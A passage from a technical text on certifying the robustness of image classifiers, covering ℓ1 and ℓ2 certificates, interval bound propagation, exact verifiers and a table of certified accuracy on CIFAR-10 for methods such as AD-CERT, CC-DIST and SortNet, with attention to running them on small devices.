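An ℓ1 certificate mainly protects against large changes to a few values. A radius of 1 covers changing one value from black to white, but not changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step, which has an ℓ1 length of 12. A Gaussian certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 also covers every ℓ1 change of up to 1, but few images get one. For networks trained with noise, Lin and colleagues list a certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 of 59.4% with sampled uniform noise and 21.8% with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

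### Certificates from bounds on each layer

For changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each input value separately, a device can calculate a range for every neuron's output. Interval bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and carries both through the network. If a neuron calculates 2x₁ − 3x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between −1 and 0. If one class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no allowed change can alter the answer.

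This takes about as much arithmetic as two ordinary passes, one for the centres of the ranges and one for their widths. It can also cover rounding errors if the device rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

The ranges are often far too wide because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess width grows with every layer, so the check usually fails on ordinary networks. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this makes it less accurate.

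More exact verifiers split the problem into many smaller cases. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that their running time can grow exponentially with network size. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran such a verifier on seven-layer networks that they had trained only against attacks, and it could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

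Current methods combine training against attacks with training for narrow ranges. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, and CC-DIST, De Palma's, also learn from a teacher network that resists attacks well but is hard to certify. Melis and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 2 or 8 brightness steps per value:

| Method | Plain accuracy, 2 steps | Certified, 2 steps | Plain accuracy, 8 steps | Certified, 8 steps |
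|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Smoothing does about as well against changes of 2 steps, where the unpruned WideResNet of Sehwag and colleagues certified 63.3%. It does much worse at 8 steps, where the ℓ2 length of a change can reach 1.74. The best network of Cohen and colleagues certified only 14% at the smaller radius of 1.5.

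SortNet is the most interesting of these methods for a small device. It is a Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm, so the device can calculate the radius from the margin in a single pass, dividing by 2L instead of √2·L. AD-CERT and CC-DIST rely on the slow verifier for their certified accuracy. A developer can run the verifier on a server to measure robustness over a test set, and the device then needs only one ordinary pass per prediction, compared with at least 11 for PREDICT. As with PREDICT, the user gets no certificate for the particular input. The device could also try interval bounds on each input, but they would certify fewer inputs than the verifier.
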